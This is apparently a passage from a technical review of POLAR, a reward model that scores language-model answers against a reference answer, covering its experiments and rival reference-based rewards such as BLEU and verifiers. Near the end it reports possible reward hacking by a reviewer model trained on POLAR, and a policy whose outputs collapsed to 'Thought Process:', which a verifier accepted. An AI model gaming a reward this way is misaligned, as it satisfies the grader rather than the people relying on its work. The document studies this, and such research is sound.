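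POLAR needed far fewer labelled examples than some, but not all, competing reward models. WorldPM, for example, learned from 15 million pairs gathered from public forums and another 100,000 from UltraFeedback. The InternLM2 reward models used more than 2.4 million, though AI systems supplied some of those labels.

### Two notions in one score

Pretraining teaches the model to give a high score when the same policy probably wrote the candidate and the reference. After training on human rankings, a high score can also mean that the candidate is nearly as good as the best available answer. In their slides, Dou and colleagues describe this second stage as aligning the model with "human comparative judgments".

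Ideally, according to the paper, annotators would rank candidates by how much each differs from the target policy's answer. In practice, they ranked all three answers by preference and were not asked which of the other two was more like the best one. Preference and similarity often produce the same ranking when the reference is good, but they are different criteria.

In fact, the ranking data don't require the model to use the reference at all. Let $q(p, y)$ be the quality of an answer, on whatever scale the staff implicitly used. One way to satisfy the loss is to score the candidate's quality and ignore the reference:

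$$r(p, a, b) = q(p, b)$$

Another is to score how close the candidate comes to the reference in quality:

$$r(p, a, b) = -\,|\,q(p, a) - q(p, b)\,|$$

When the reference is the best of the three, the second rule gives $y_2$ a lead over $y_3$ of $-(q_1 - q_2) + (q_1 - q_3) = q_2 - q_3$. That is exactly its lead under the first rule. The two rules therefore have the same loss on every example, and no amount of ranking data in this format could favour one over the other. They come apart as soon as the reference is bad:

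| Scoring rule | Reference of quality 9, candidates of quality 7 and 4 | Reference of quality 2, candidates of quality 8 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the candidate | The 7 leads by 3 | The 8 leads by 6 |
| Closeness to the reference in quality | The 7 leads by 3 | The 2 leads by 6 |

A real network might not follow either rule exactly. It probably also retains what it learned about sources, since 470 updates are unlikely to have erased it. If the bad candidate resembled the bad reference, a preference for the reference's source would favour that candidate too.

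### What the published scores show

The best available evidence about the mixture is a few POLAR-7B scores that the developers published for two prompts, the "strawberry" question and a request for a summary of *Dune*. Because the developers chose the prompts, these examples can show how the score can behave, but not how often it behaves that way.

Dou and colleagues scored eight answers to the strawberry question against a short reference, "There are 3 'r's in the word 'strawberry'." InternLM's repository has a similar run whose reference also spells out the word letter by letter. Because the references differ, the numbers below can be compared only within a column.

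| Candidate | Short reference | Reference that spells out the word |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| "There are 3 'r's in the word 'strawberry'." | 0.69 (the copy) | −6.71 |
| "The word 'strawberry' contains 3 'r's." | −1.34 | – |
| Spells out the word, counts three, answers three | −6.48 | −2.01 |
| Spells out the word, counts two, answers three | −9.29 | −7.11 |
| Spells out the word, counts three, answers two | −9.56 | −7.13 |
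| Spells out the word, counts two, answers two | −10.94 | −8.47 |
| "There are 2 'r's in the word 'strawberry'." | −9.52 | −10.82 |
| "The word 'strawberry' contains 2 'r's." | −9.93 | – |

The score clearly doesn't measure shared words. "There are 2 'r's" differs from the short reference by a single character but scores about 8 points below a correct sentence with a different construction. In both runs, every answer with sound reasoning and the right total outscores every answer with a mistake. The model even penalises the answer that miscounts the letters but then states the right total.

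Form also matters a great deal. With the short reference, the reworded short answer scores 5.1 points higher than the correct spelled-out one, even though both are right and the spelled-out one shows its working. Changing the final total from two to three in a spelled-out answer adds only 3.1 points, so dropping the working would raise the score more than correcting the total. In the other run, the pattern is reversed, and the correct short answer scores 4.7 points lower than the correct spelled-out one. That gap is larger than the short answer's 4.1-point lead over its own wrong version. The correct short answer beats the answer that miscounts and then says "three" by only 0.4 points.

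The model seems to be most sensitive to mistakes in answers that already have the reference's form. With the short reference, "contains 3" scores 8.6 points higher than "contains 2".

In reinforcement learning, a gap of 5.1 points between two correct answers would multiply the odds of the short answer over the spelled-out one by about 170, under the exact solution to the penalised objective with $\beta = 1$.

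The short and spelled-out answers change order between the columns, with the preferred form following the reference. The spelled-out candidates write "3" in one run and "three" in the other, but that hardly explains a reversal of this size. A score that depended only on the candidate's quality would rank the two forms the same way in both runs, so the human rankings did not turn POLAR into an ordinary reward model that ignores its reference. Without scores from the base version, it is impossible to tell whether the preference for a matching form is left over from policy discrimination or was reinforced by the rankings.

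The *Dune* prompt asks for one short, witty sentence about the first book. The reference answer is a joke about a royal teenager who finds that life is a beach without the ocean. The table adds a count of how many of the reference's 17 words each candidate shares.

| Candidate | Words shared with the reference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 17 | 0.47 |
| A different joke, comparing the plot to *Game of Thrones* | 0 | −6.92 |
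| Near-copy with wizards and magic in place of spice and sandworms | 14 | −7.71 |
| Witty but far too long | 5 | −8.43 |
| Accurate and short, but without wit | 2 | −8.65 |
| Short and witty, but drawing on several of the books | 0 | −10.36 |

Word overlap can't explain this order either, since the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates, apart from the copy, both share no words with the reference. Dou and colleagues conclude that the model weighs several criteria, not just similarity in meaning. The different joke scores higher than the near-copy with false details, but only by 0.8 points, which is a 69% preference on the Bradley-Terry scale.

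More surprisingly, the line about wizards scores 0.9 points higher than the accurate summary without wit. The prompt asked for wit, so a person might also prefer an inaccurate joke to a dull, accurate sentence. Or the line may get credit for the 14 words it shares with the reference. This example doesn't show which explanation is right, because the candidate most similar to the reference is also one of the funny ones. The developers note that the last candidate covers more than the first book, which is a plausible reason for its low score, but no other candidate has that fault alone.

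The exact copy scores 7.4 points higher than the best of the other five answers, which span only 3.4 points. That is a lot of credit for reproducing one answer to a request that has countless good ones.

### A test with a bad reference

The reference is a good answer in all of these examples, in the ranking data, and in the preference tests. To find out whether similarity or quality determines the score when the two conflict, someone would have to give the model a bad reference and two candidates, one that shares the reference's faults and one that is better but different.

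A simple test is to change the reference in an example from *POLAR-7B*, the model's download page. The question is about the capital of China, and the reference is "Beijing." The candidate "Beijing." scores −0.57 and "Shanghai." scores −11.03. The test would make "Shanghai." the reference and score both candidates again. If "Shanghai." then scores higher, closeness to the reference affects the score more than factual accuracy does in this example.

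Exact copies of the reference seem to get unusually high scores, so a fairer test would reword the wrong answer. If the reference is "There are 2 'r's in the word 'strawberry'.", the candidates could be "The word 'strawberry' contains 2 'r's." and "The word 'strawberry' contains 3 'r's." Varying the wording and the correctness separately would show how much each affects the score. Running the same test on *POLAR-7B-Base* could show whether training on human rankings made the model more or less likely to score a correct answer above one that agrees with a wrong reference.

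No one appears to have published results of this test for either version. The closest evidence is in the paper's remarks on its limitations, where Dou and colleagues describe preliminary trials that used reference answers from other prompts with a similar reasoning structure. The model could still give higher scores to correct answers. Such a reference doesn't contain the right answer to the new question, so the model must have judged correctness partly by other means. But the paper gives no numbers for these trials, and the borrowed references didn't endorse a wrong answer to the question being scored.

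Later work that uses the reward hasn't settled what closeness means either. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews and rebuttals, includes a POLAR score in its reward and interprets it as "semantic alignment with reference outputs". The score rose steadily throughout training, but if the references are good, it would do so under both notions of closeness.

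The nearest published experiment used a different kind of grader. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models mark answers as correct or incorrect against a supplied reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, such as another person's name, and kept only the cases where the replacement contradicted what the judging model believed. Each judge saw both an answer that matched the true reference and one that matched the false reference, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would be right half the time.

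On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. Accuracy fell most when the candidate answer agreed with the false reference, because the judges often marked it wrong anyway. The loss almost disappeared when the replacement matched the judge's own belief, so the judges could compare answers but made errors when the reference conflicted with their beliefs. Larger models did no better in general, but GPT-5 dropped only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version.

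POLAR might behave differently. It isn't instructed to follow the reference, and its training never included a case in which following the reference was a mistake. But it started out as a language model, and its own knowledge could compete with a false reference in the same way. Lee and colleagues count it as a failure when a judge overrules the reference, since an evaluator is supposed to apply the answer key it is given. In reinforcement learning with a faulty reference, overruling the reference would keep the policy from learning the fault. The person who supplies the reference would also have less control over the reward than they might think.

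## What the experiments on POLAR show

Dou and colleagues measured how often POLAR's scores agree with preference rankings. They also used it to train four language models, which they compared on 20 benchmarks. POLAR-7B had a higher average than the competing reward models in both tests. In the preference test, most of its advantage comes from having a reference answer at all. In the training test, learning to tell policies apart seems to help, but the experiments don't show why.

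### Choosing between the second and third answers

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark behind most of the preference test. Several people, including Dou, worked on both *RMB* and the POLAR paper. The benchmark has about 3,200 prompts, mainly from real conversations with chatbots, and answers from 14 language models. To rank the answers, GPT-4 listed five features that a good answer to each prompt should have, then scored every answer on a five-point scale by how well it matched them. On a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4's preferences agreed with those of human annotators 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness.

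A conventional reward model scores the two answers in each pair separately, with no reference. POLAR needs a reference, so the test doesn't work for it in this form. Using the better answer as the reference wouldn't help, because POLAR would compare that answer with itself, and it gives exact copies very high scores. Ordinary leaderboards for reward models have the same problem.

Dou and colleagues therefore adapted the test to the format of POLAR's ranking data, with the top-ranked answer as the reference and the next two as candidates. They also added questions from users of online platforms, with answers ranked by human annotators. They tested the competing reward models both in the usual way and with the reference in the prompt.

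The paper's abstract highlights two results. It gives POLAR-7B an accuracy of 81.0% on questions about science and technology (STEM), compared with 54.8% for existing reward models, and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 57.9%. Those are not the competitors' best results: with the reference in its prompt, InternLM2-Reward-20B reached 60.7% on STEM and 60.5% on creative writing. The overall averages are much closer together:

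| Reward model | Uses the reference | STEM | Creative writing | Harmlessness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-7B | Yes | 81.0% | 85.5% | 77.7% | 76.3% |
| POLAR-1.8B | Yes | 79.8% | 85.5% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| 7B model trained only on POLAR's human rankings | Yes | 77.4% | 86.8% | 78.4% | 76.5% |
| The same, trained without references | No | 54.8% | 65.8% | 74.0% | 70.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | No | 54.8% | 56.6% | 75.9% | 72.4% |
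| Skywork-Reward-27B | Yes | 52.4% | 60.5% | 76.1% | 70.6% |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | No | 52.4% | 51.3% | 66.8% | 66.7% |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | Yes | 60.7% | 60.5% | 64.8% | 64.5% |
| OpenAI text embeddings | Yes | 72.9% | 78.1% | 66.1% | 65.5% |

POLAR-1.8B leads Skywork-Reward-27B by only 1.6 points overall, but an unweighted mean of the paper's twelve categories would give it a lead of 8.3 points (74.8% against 66.5%). The published averages must therefore weight some categories more heavily, presumably because those categories contain more questions. POLAR's largest leads seem to be in categories with few questions.

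The paper doesn't give the category sizes, and the counts in *RMB* can't be used instead because that benchmark has no STEM category. But the sizes can be estimated from the percentages. Apart from the embedding results, every STEM score matches a whole number of questions out of 84, and every creative-writing score matches a whole number out of 76. If those sizes are right, the two headline gains are 22 and 21 questions. By the same method, an estimated majority of all the questions are in the harmlessness category, where Skywork-Reward-27B scores slightly higher than POLAR-1.8B.

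The gains are too large to be due to chance, even with so few questions, but they are weak evidence of how POLAR would do on a typical prompt.

### How much the reference explains

The embedding result is the most revealing one in the table. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the reward is the similarity between the candidate's list and the reference's. OpenAI's model was not built to judge answers, and nobody trained it on these rankings. It still covers about 60% of the distance between the best outside reward model in the table and POLAR-7B on STEM, and about 70% on creative writing. (Its percentages don't fit 84 and 76 questions, so Dou and colleagues may have run it on a slightly different set.)

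A good reference makes STEM answers easier to compare, because the reward model only has to identify which candidate reaches the same result. Without a reference, it has to determine which of the two answers is correct, and the competitors did barely better than guessing.

The reference probably helps with creative writing for another reason. In the questions from RMB, GPT-4 scored all the answers to a prompt against the same five features. The reference is the top-ranked answer, so it is an example of what scores well on those features, and a candidate that resembles it is likely to have scored well too. A developer would usually have a less informative reference in training, because nobody has checked that the supplied answer is the best of several.

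This general kind of similarity works less well on other tasks. Embeddings score almost 12 points below POLAR-7B on harmlessness, perhaps because a refusal and dangerous instructions can share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They score 47.1% on coding, slightly worse than guessing.

Dou and colleagues isolated the effect of POLAR's pretraining by training a model of the same size without it. They took the ordinary 7-billion-parameter language model from which POLAR-7B started and trained it on the same human rankings, with references. It scored 76.5% overall, compared with POLAR-7B's 76.3%. On the assumed category sizes, it answered three fewer STEM questions correctly than POLAR-7B and one more creative writing question. Removing the references cut its overall accuracy to 70.8%. At 1.8 billion parameters, references added 9.3 points and pretraining added 1.4.

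This test is evidence that references help, along with some training in how to use them. At 7 billion parameters, it provides no evidence that policy discrimination helps. The abstract nevertheless presents the gains on STEM and creative writing as a benefit over "traditional non-pre-trained methods".

There may also be little room left for improvement. GPT-4's labels agree with people only 75% to 78% of the time, and second- and third-ranked answers are probably harder to separate than the average pair. Once reward models score in the mid-seventies, a difference of a point or two could easily reflect GPT-4's preferences more than people's.

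### Training four language models

The second test is closer to POLAR's intended use. Dou and colleagues collected 1.25 million prompts, mostly from public instruction collections such as UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. For each prompt, they generated a reference answer with GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3, chosen at random. No human annotators helped build this dataset.

They then trained four policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The training prompts were the same whichever reward model supplied the scores. Each run for the three smaller policies took 32 GPUs about two days. The averages over the 20 benchmarks were as follows:

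| Policy | Before training | With WorldPM-72B | With POLAR-1.8B | With POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

WorldPM-72B was the strongest of the five competing reward models for every policy. POLAR-7B, with about a tenth of the parameters, beat it by 2.1 to 6.7 points, and even POLAR-1.8B beat it each time.

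The gains are uneven. Llama-3.1-8B's score on AlpacaEval rose from 23.73 to 72.30, while its scores on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH-500 rose by 5.0 and 4.2 points. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench account for 59% of Llama's total gain and 62% of Qwen2.5-32B's. All three use a language model to judge answers to open-ended requests. Such a judge may well favour answers written in the style of leading models, and POLAR rewarded the policies for getting closer to those models' answers.

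Style does not explain the whole result, though, because POLAR-7B raised the average in all six of the paper's benchmark categories, including coding, mathematics and knowledge, for all four policies. The competing reward models often improved the judged answers but lowered other scores. Training Llama with InternLM2-Reward-7B raised its average on general tasks from 15.59 to 25.37 but lowered its coding average from 70.69 to 59.24. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same reward model's gains and losses cancelled out, leaving the overall average unchanged at 54.95. WorldPM-72B caused smaller losses, but it still reduced Qwen2.5-7B's scores in coding, mathematics and knowledge.

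This is probably the best evidence for POLAR in the paper. A policy trained on an absolute score can drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, and a good reference for every prompt leaves less room for that drift. Some individual scores fell with POLAR, however. Llama's score on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, dropped by 10 points with POLAR-7B.

### Dividing up the gain

Dou and colleagues repeated the training of InternLM3-8B with simpler versions of the reward model, so the gain can be divided into steps.

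| Reward used to train InternLM3-8B | 1.8B reward model | 7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| Human rankings, without references | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Human rankings, with references | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Human rankings, references and policy pretraining (POLAR) | 62.60 | 63.18 |

With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the total gain is 6.69 points. Training an ordinary reward model on POLAR's human rankings provides 3.24 points, nearly half. Giving the reward model references adds 1.03, and pretraining adds the remaining 2.42. With the smaller reward model, the rankings alone add less (1.11 points), while references (1.85) and pretraining (3.15) add more.

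Pretraining therefore matters more here than it did in the preference test, where it made no difference at the larger size. It helps the larger reward model less than the smaller one, which counts slightly against the argument that POLAR should keep improving with scale, but two sizes and one policy are too few to establish a trend. The team averaged its results over several random seeds and did not publish the spread, so it is also hard to judge the significance of a half-point difference.

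In the ablation, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model, with neither references nor pretraining, brought InternLM3-8B to 59.73, while Skywork-Reward-27B, almost four times as large, brought it to 58.34. Part of POLAR's lead over Skywork must therefore come from its human rankings or from the language model it started with. The rankings have an advantage in this experiment because their prompts come from the same kinds of sources as the reinforcement learning prompts. Adding references, still without pretraining, raised InternLM3-8B's score to 60.76, slightly above the 60.49 it reached with WorldPM-72B.

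Dou and colleagues tested whether the reference answers alone could explain the gains with POLAR, since the answers came from much stronger models and a policy can learn from them without a reward model. They used the same prompts and references for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the policy directly to reproduce the reference answers. InternLM3-8B ended at 56.44, almost exactly where it started. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 54.95 to 54.66, and Qwen2.5-32B rose from 64.49 to 65.82, well short of the 70.47 it reached with POLAR.

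Supervised training to copy answers raised InternLM3-8B's scores by 9 points on Arena-Hard and 5.6 on AlpacaEval, but lowered them by 9.3 points on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 5 on MATH-500. This training pushes a model towards every word of an answer that it might never have written itself, whereas reinforcement learning only makes some of the policy's own answers more likely.

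The comparison is good evidence that the references alone don't explain the gain. But supervised training and POLAR differ in the whole method of learning, so the comparison doesn't show whether POLAR's reward is better than any other reward that compares answers with the same references.

### Does policy discrimination explain the result?

Dou and colleagues attribute the better training results primarily to pretraining, which they say teaches the reward model subtle distinctions between policies. The 2.42-point gain supports a more modest claim, that something about the pretraining helped one policy. Several aspects of the pretraining could explain the gain.

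POLAR-7B's advantage over its counterpart without pretraining may come from the extra training itself. POLAR-7B was pretrained on 3.6 trillion tokens, many of them generated by larger models. Perhaps any long training on comparing texts would have produced a similar improvement. A fair control would use the same texts with a different task, such as distinguishing continuations of one prompt from continuations of another, but the paper doesn't include one.

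Another possibility is that pretraining makes the reward more sensitive to how an answer is written, and that the benchmarks reward this. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, about 64% of the improvement from pretraining comes from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench. Another 18% comes from FoFo, which tests whether answers follow detailed formatting rules. These four of the 20 benchmarks therefore account for more than four-fifths of the improvement, and style or layout can plausibly affect the score on each. One would expect this if a reward model trained to recognise a text's source pulled the policy towards the style of GPT-4o and DeepSeek. Pretraining also adds about 1.4 points on each mathematics benchmark. Style is less likely to explain these gains, but they are small.

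The comparison with outside reward models is even harder to interpret. POLAR had a leading model's answer to every prompt as a reference, while the reported results for its competitors come from runs without references. Dou and colleagues tried giving the competitors the same references and found that they consistently did worse. However, these models had never learned to use a reference, and the prompt oddly described a user who gives the assistant the desired output and then asks it to "provide your own unique response". An answer close to the reference would arguably violate that instruction, but POLAR would score it highly.

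The most useful missing experiment would keep the policy, prompts and references fixed and change only the measure of closeness. The reward could be word overlap, embedding similarity or a language model's comparison of the two answers. Dou and colleagues tested embeddings only in the preference test. Other researchers have trained policies with BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, but did not compare it directly with POLAR, as the next section describes. Without that comparison, the results are stronger evidence for reinforcement learning towards good references than for using policy discrimination to measure closeness.

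### Why the two tests disagree

Preference accuracy was a poor predictor of training results. POLAR-1.8B and POLAR-7B differ by 2.3 points on the preference test, which Dou and colleagues describe as similar performance. Training with the larger model gave better results by only about 0.6 points for InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but by 1.9 for Qwen2.5-32B and 3.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. POLAR-7B and its counterpart without pretraining have nearly the same preference accuracy, but the results of training with them differ by 2.42 points.

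Dou and colleagues conclude that preference tests miss some of what makes a reward model useful, and there are good reasons to expect this. Accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, so a lead of 0.1 counts the same as a lead of 10, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap. The test answers are also fixed, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones and moves towards those that the reward model overrates.

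Zhou and colleagues had raised a similar concern about pairs. They proposed a harder test in which the reward model has to score one good answer above every worse answer in a list. Results on this test correlated more closely than results on pairs with how well reward models chose the best of several answers on other benchmarks. Choosing from a fixed set of answers still involves no training, and Dou and colleagues don't report results for POLAR on the list test.

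The POLAR paper compares POLAR with embeddings only on the preference test. If that test can't detect the benefit of pretraining, it also can't show how well embeddings would work as a reward in training.

### Later uses

InternLM has since published one more training result in its code repository. It trained Qwen3-8B, a newer model that reasons before it answers, with POLAR and a public dataset of answers distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Scores rose on all 18 benchmarks listed. As in the earlier results, WildBench improved much more, from 58.43 to 72.09, than the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, which rose by 0.3 and 1.2 points. MBPP, a coding benchmark, improved by more than 9 points. The repository has no results for a different reward or for supervised training on the same answers, so the run shows that the recipe works on a stronger policy but not how much POLAR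 contributed.

Shanghai AI Laboratory also used POLAR to train a much larger model, the 241-billion-parameter scientific model described in *Intern-S1* (2025). The model trained on more than 1,000 kinds of task at once. Rules, verification models and feedback from the task environment supplied the reward where answers were easy to check, and POLAR supplied it for tasks such as creative writing and chat. This division is sensible, and using POLAR in a flagship model shows that the laboratory trusted the method. However, the headline benchmarks cover general reasoning and science, so they provide little evidence of how well POLAR works as a reward for creative writing.

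*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* offers more direct evidence, because it reports both POLAR scores and human judgments. The team trained one model to write reviews and another to write authors' replies, using human-written reviews and replies as references. POLAR-7B's score was one of four parts of the reward, and the others were checks on format, citations and use of a search tool. To keep extreme scores from dominating, the team converted each POLAR score $s$ into $2\tanh(s/10)$, which lies between −2 and 2.

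Annotators then compared reviews from five systems with reviews written by people:

| System | Average POLAR score | Share of comparisons won against human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| InternReviewer | −0.91 | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | −2.05 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B (InternReviewer before training) | −2.36 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −4.26 | 25% |

The four systems that were not trained on POLAR's score rank in the same order by that score and by win rate with the annotators, which is some evidence that POLAR measures quality. InternReviewer, which was trained on the score, has the highest score by a wide margin but ranks second with the annotators. This could be an early sign of reward hacking, or it could be noise. All the win rates are multiples of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 comparisons per system. In that case, InternReviewer and GPT-5.2 differ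 by a single comparison.

For replies to reviewers, the trained model ranked first in both POLAR score and annotator preference. POLAR scored GPT-5.2 above the untrained Qwen model, but annotators preferred the Qwen model's replies, which had a win rate of 70%, compared with 55% for GPT-5.2's.

The annotators' choices also give some reason to doubt that human reviews are the right target. They preferred the starting model's reviews to the human ones four times out of five, so a policy that matched the human reviews perfectly might have been worse than the starting model. Training brought the model closer to the human reviews by POLAR's measure, but its win rate still rose slightly.

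POLAR may have had little to do with that rise. Applying the formula to the average scores shows that the POLAR term contributed about 0.28 of the total reward increase of about 3.9 during training. Nearly all the rest came from better citations, fewer invented references and better use of the search tool. The main results don't include a run without the POLAR term.

Both projects come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, where POLAR was developed. No independent replication of the training results appears to have been published by December 2026, although a limited search could have missed one. Dou and colleagues planned to train larger models, but InternLM's public collection still contains only the four original models from July 2025.

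## Other rewards that compare an answer with a reference answer

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the reference answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra". One candidate is "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Five of its six words also appear in the reference, so its unigram precision (the share of its words that match) is 5/6. The other candidate is the single word "Canberra". Its precision is 1, but BLEU, a standard measure of shared wording, multiplies the score of an answer this short by $e^{-5}$, about 0.007, so the wrong answer scores far higher. A program that checks only the final answer gives "Canberra" 1 and "Sydney" 0.

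Both rewards use the same reference but disagree because they count different things as similar. This section starts with methods that measure shared wording and ends with judges that assess quality using the reference. Most of these methods need much less training than POLAR. The next section covers discriminators trained alongside the policy.

### The same words

Researchers devised BLEU in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. It combines the precision of single words with that of longer sequences:

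$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c > r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r\end{cases}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, $c$ is the candidate's length and $r$ the reference's. BP is the brevity penalty, which prevents a candidate from scoring well with a few safe words. Ignoring capital letters, the example works out as follows:

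| Candidate | Unigram precision | Brevity penalty | BLEU | Final-answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | 5/6 | 1 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Canberra | 1 | 0.007 | at most 0.007 | 1 |

An exact copy of the reference gets the highest score. A correct answer scores lower if it is brief, uses other words, or even puts the same words in another order. It also scores lower if it explains more than the reference does, because the extra words reduce its precision.

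Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU works surprisingly well as a reward for open-ended tasks. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers, and had language models write reference answers. With five references per prompt, BLEU matched the user's choice 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer answer and 76.7% for a conventional reward model with 8 billion parameters. For a 27-billion-parameter reward model, the paper gives 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its results. With a single reference written by a strong model, BLEU still matched the user's choice over 72% of the time.

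The Sydney example is misleading because chatbots' answers are rarely near-copies of a reference with one word changed. One of the prompts asks for the world's population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. One answer gives the same figure as the reference, 6.1 billion, and labels the two languages. It has a BLEU score of 0.18, and the other answer has 0.10. When overlap is this low, a matching number or heading can decide which answer scores higher. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where the same result can be written in many ways.

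Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward for reinforcement learning. They trained three models on the 5,000 prompts where the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores, and compared them with models trained in other ways on the same prompts. The table gives averages over four benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
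| Reinforcement learning, random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised on the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised on the references, as many updates as reinforcement learning | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU comes close to the reward model, and the random rewards show that the gain doesn't come from reinforcement learning as such. In the last row, training the model to reproduce the references with the same number of updates did better than BLEU for both Qwen models and equally well for Llama.

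That seems to conflict with the POLAR experiments, where supervised training on the references helped little. But the losses there were in reasoning and mathematics, which BLEUBERI didn't test. All four of its benchmarks use a language model to judge open-ended answers.

On two of three sets of questions, the Qwen2.5-7B model trained with BLEU made more accurate claims than the versions trained with the reward model or by supervised learning. On the third set, it tied with the version trained with the reward model. The automatic measure checks whether the claims in an answer are accurate, not whether they answer the question. Still, the result makes sense, because BLEU can reward an answer for including facts from a good reference when those facts affect the wording.

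On creative tasks, the same model scored 66.7, against 67.2 for the version trained with the reward model, so using a single reference didn't obviously hurt its score. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs of answers, one annotator rated the BLEU version's answer at least as good 67.5% of the time and the other 52.5%. Both figures include ties, so the second annotator may have preferred the reward model's version overall. Both annotators also co-wrote the paper.

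### The same meaning

Embeddings, the measure of text similarity from the POLAR preference test, can also serve as a reward. The usual formula is the cosine of the angle between the candidate's list of numbers, $e(y)$, and the reference's:

$$r(y, y^*) = \frac{e(y)\cdot e(y^*)}{\lVert e(y)\rVert\,\lVert e(y^*)\rVert}$$

A copy of the reference scores 1, and "Canberra is the capital of Australia" should score almost as high. But the Sydney sentence is also likely to score well, because an embedding reflects a text's topic, and that sentence has the same topic as the reference and nearly the same wording. The correct answers most at risk of a low score are those whose content differs from the reference, such as a good story with another plot.

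BERTScore compares texts token by token. It computes a vector for each token in its context, pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities in both directions:

$$P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\cos(y_i, y^*_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\,\cos(y_i, y^*_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ measures how much of the candidate has a counterpart in the reference, and $R$ measures how much of the reference has one in the candidate. This helps with synonyms, but it probably still ranks the answers in the Canberra example in the wrong order. The Sydney sentence has five nearly perfect matches and one approximate match between two Australian cities. The one-word answer has a low $R$ because it contains no good counterpart for most of the reference.

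BERTScore has no clear advantage over counting words as a reward. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward on the same 1,000 prompts, with the same five references per prompt, and both runs averaged 44.2.

### The same final answer

A verifier extracts the final answer from the candidate and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference:

$$r(y, y^*) = \mathbb{1}\{y \equiv y^*\}$$

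Every answer with the right conclusion gets the highest score, so a policy gains nothing by copying the reference's style. This is the only method here that ignores form completely, at least in theory. However, it only works for tasks with a definite answer, and it gives full marks to a correct result reached by faulty reasoning.

Real verifiers fall short of the formula. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. Rule-based verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, and they accept 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. The settings matter as much as the method. Four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically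 identical to the reference.

A language model can make the comparison instead, and it handles unfamiliar notation better. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examines 168 cases in which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about whether an answer, such as an equation or matrix, matched the reference. Human labels agreed with o3 in 158 of them (94.05%). Because the sample contains only disagreements, it doesn't show how often either verifier is right overall.

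Model-based verifiers tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark, while a rule-based checker accepted none. Some verifiers even accept answers with no content. In one training run, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the verifier accepted. Even a verifier that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

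### Reasoning that makes the reference likely

The policy itself can take over the comparison. VeriFree, a method that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced, lets the policy write out its reasoning $z$ but not its final answer. The training program inserts the reference answer at that point and computes the probability that the policy would have written it:

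$$r(x, z, y^*) = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

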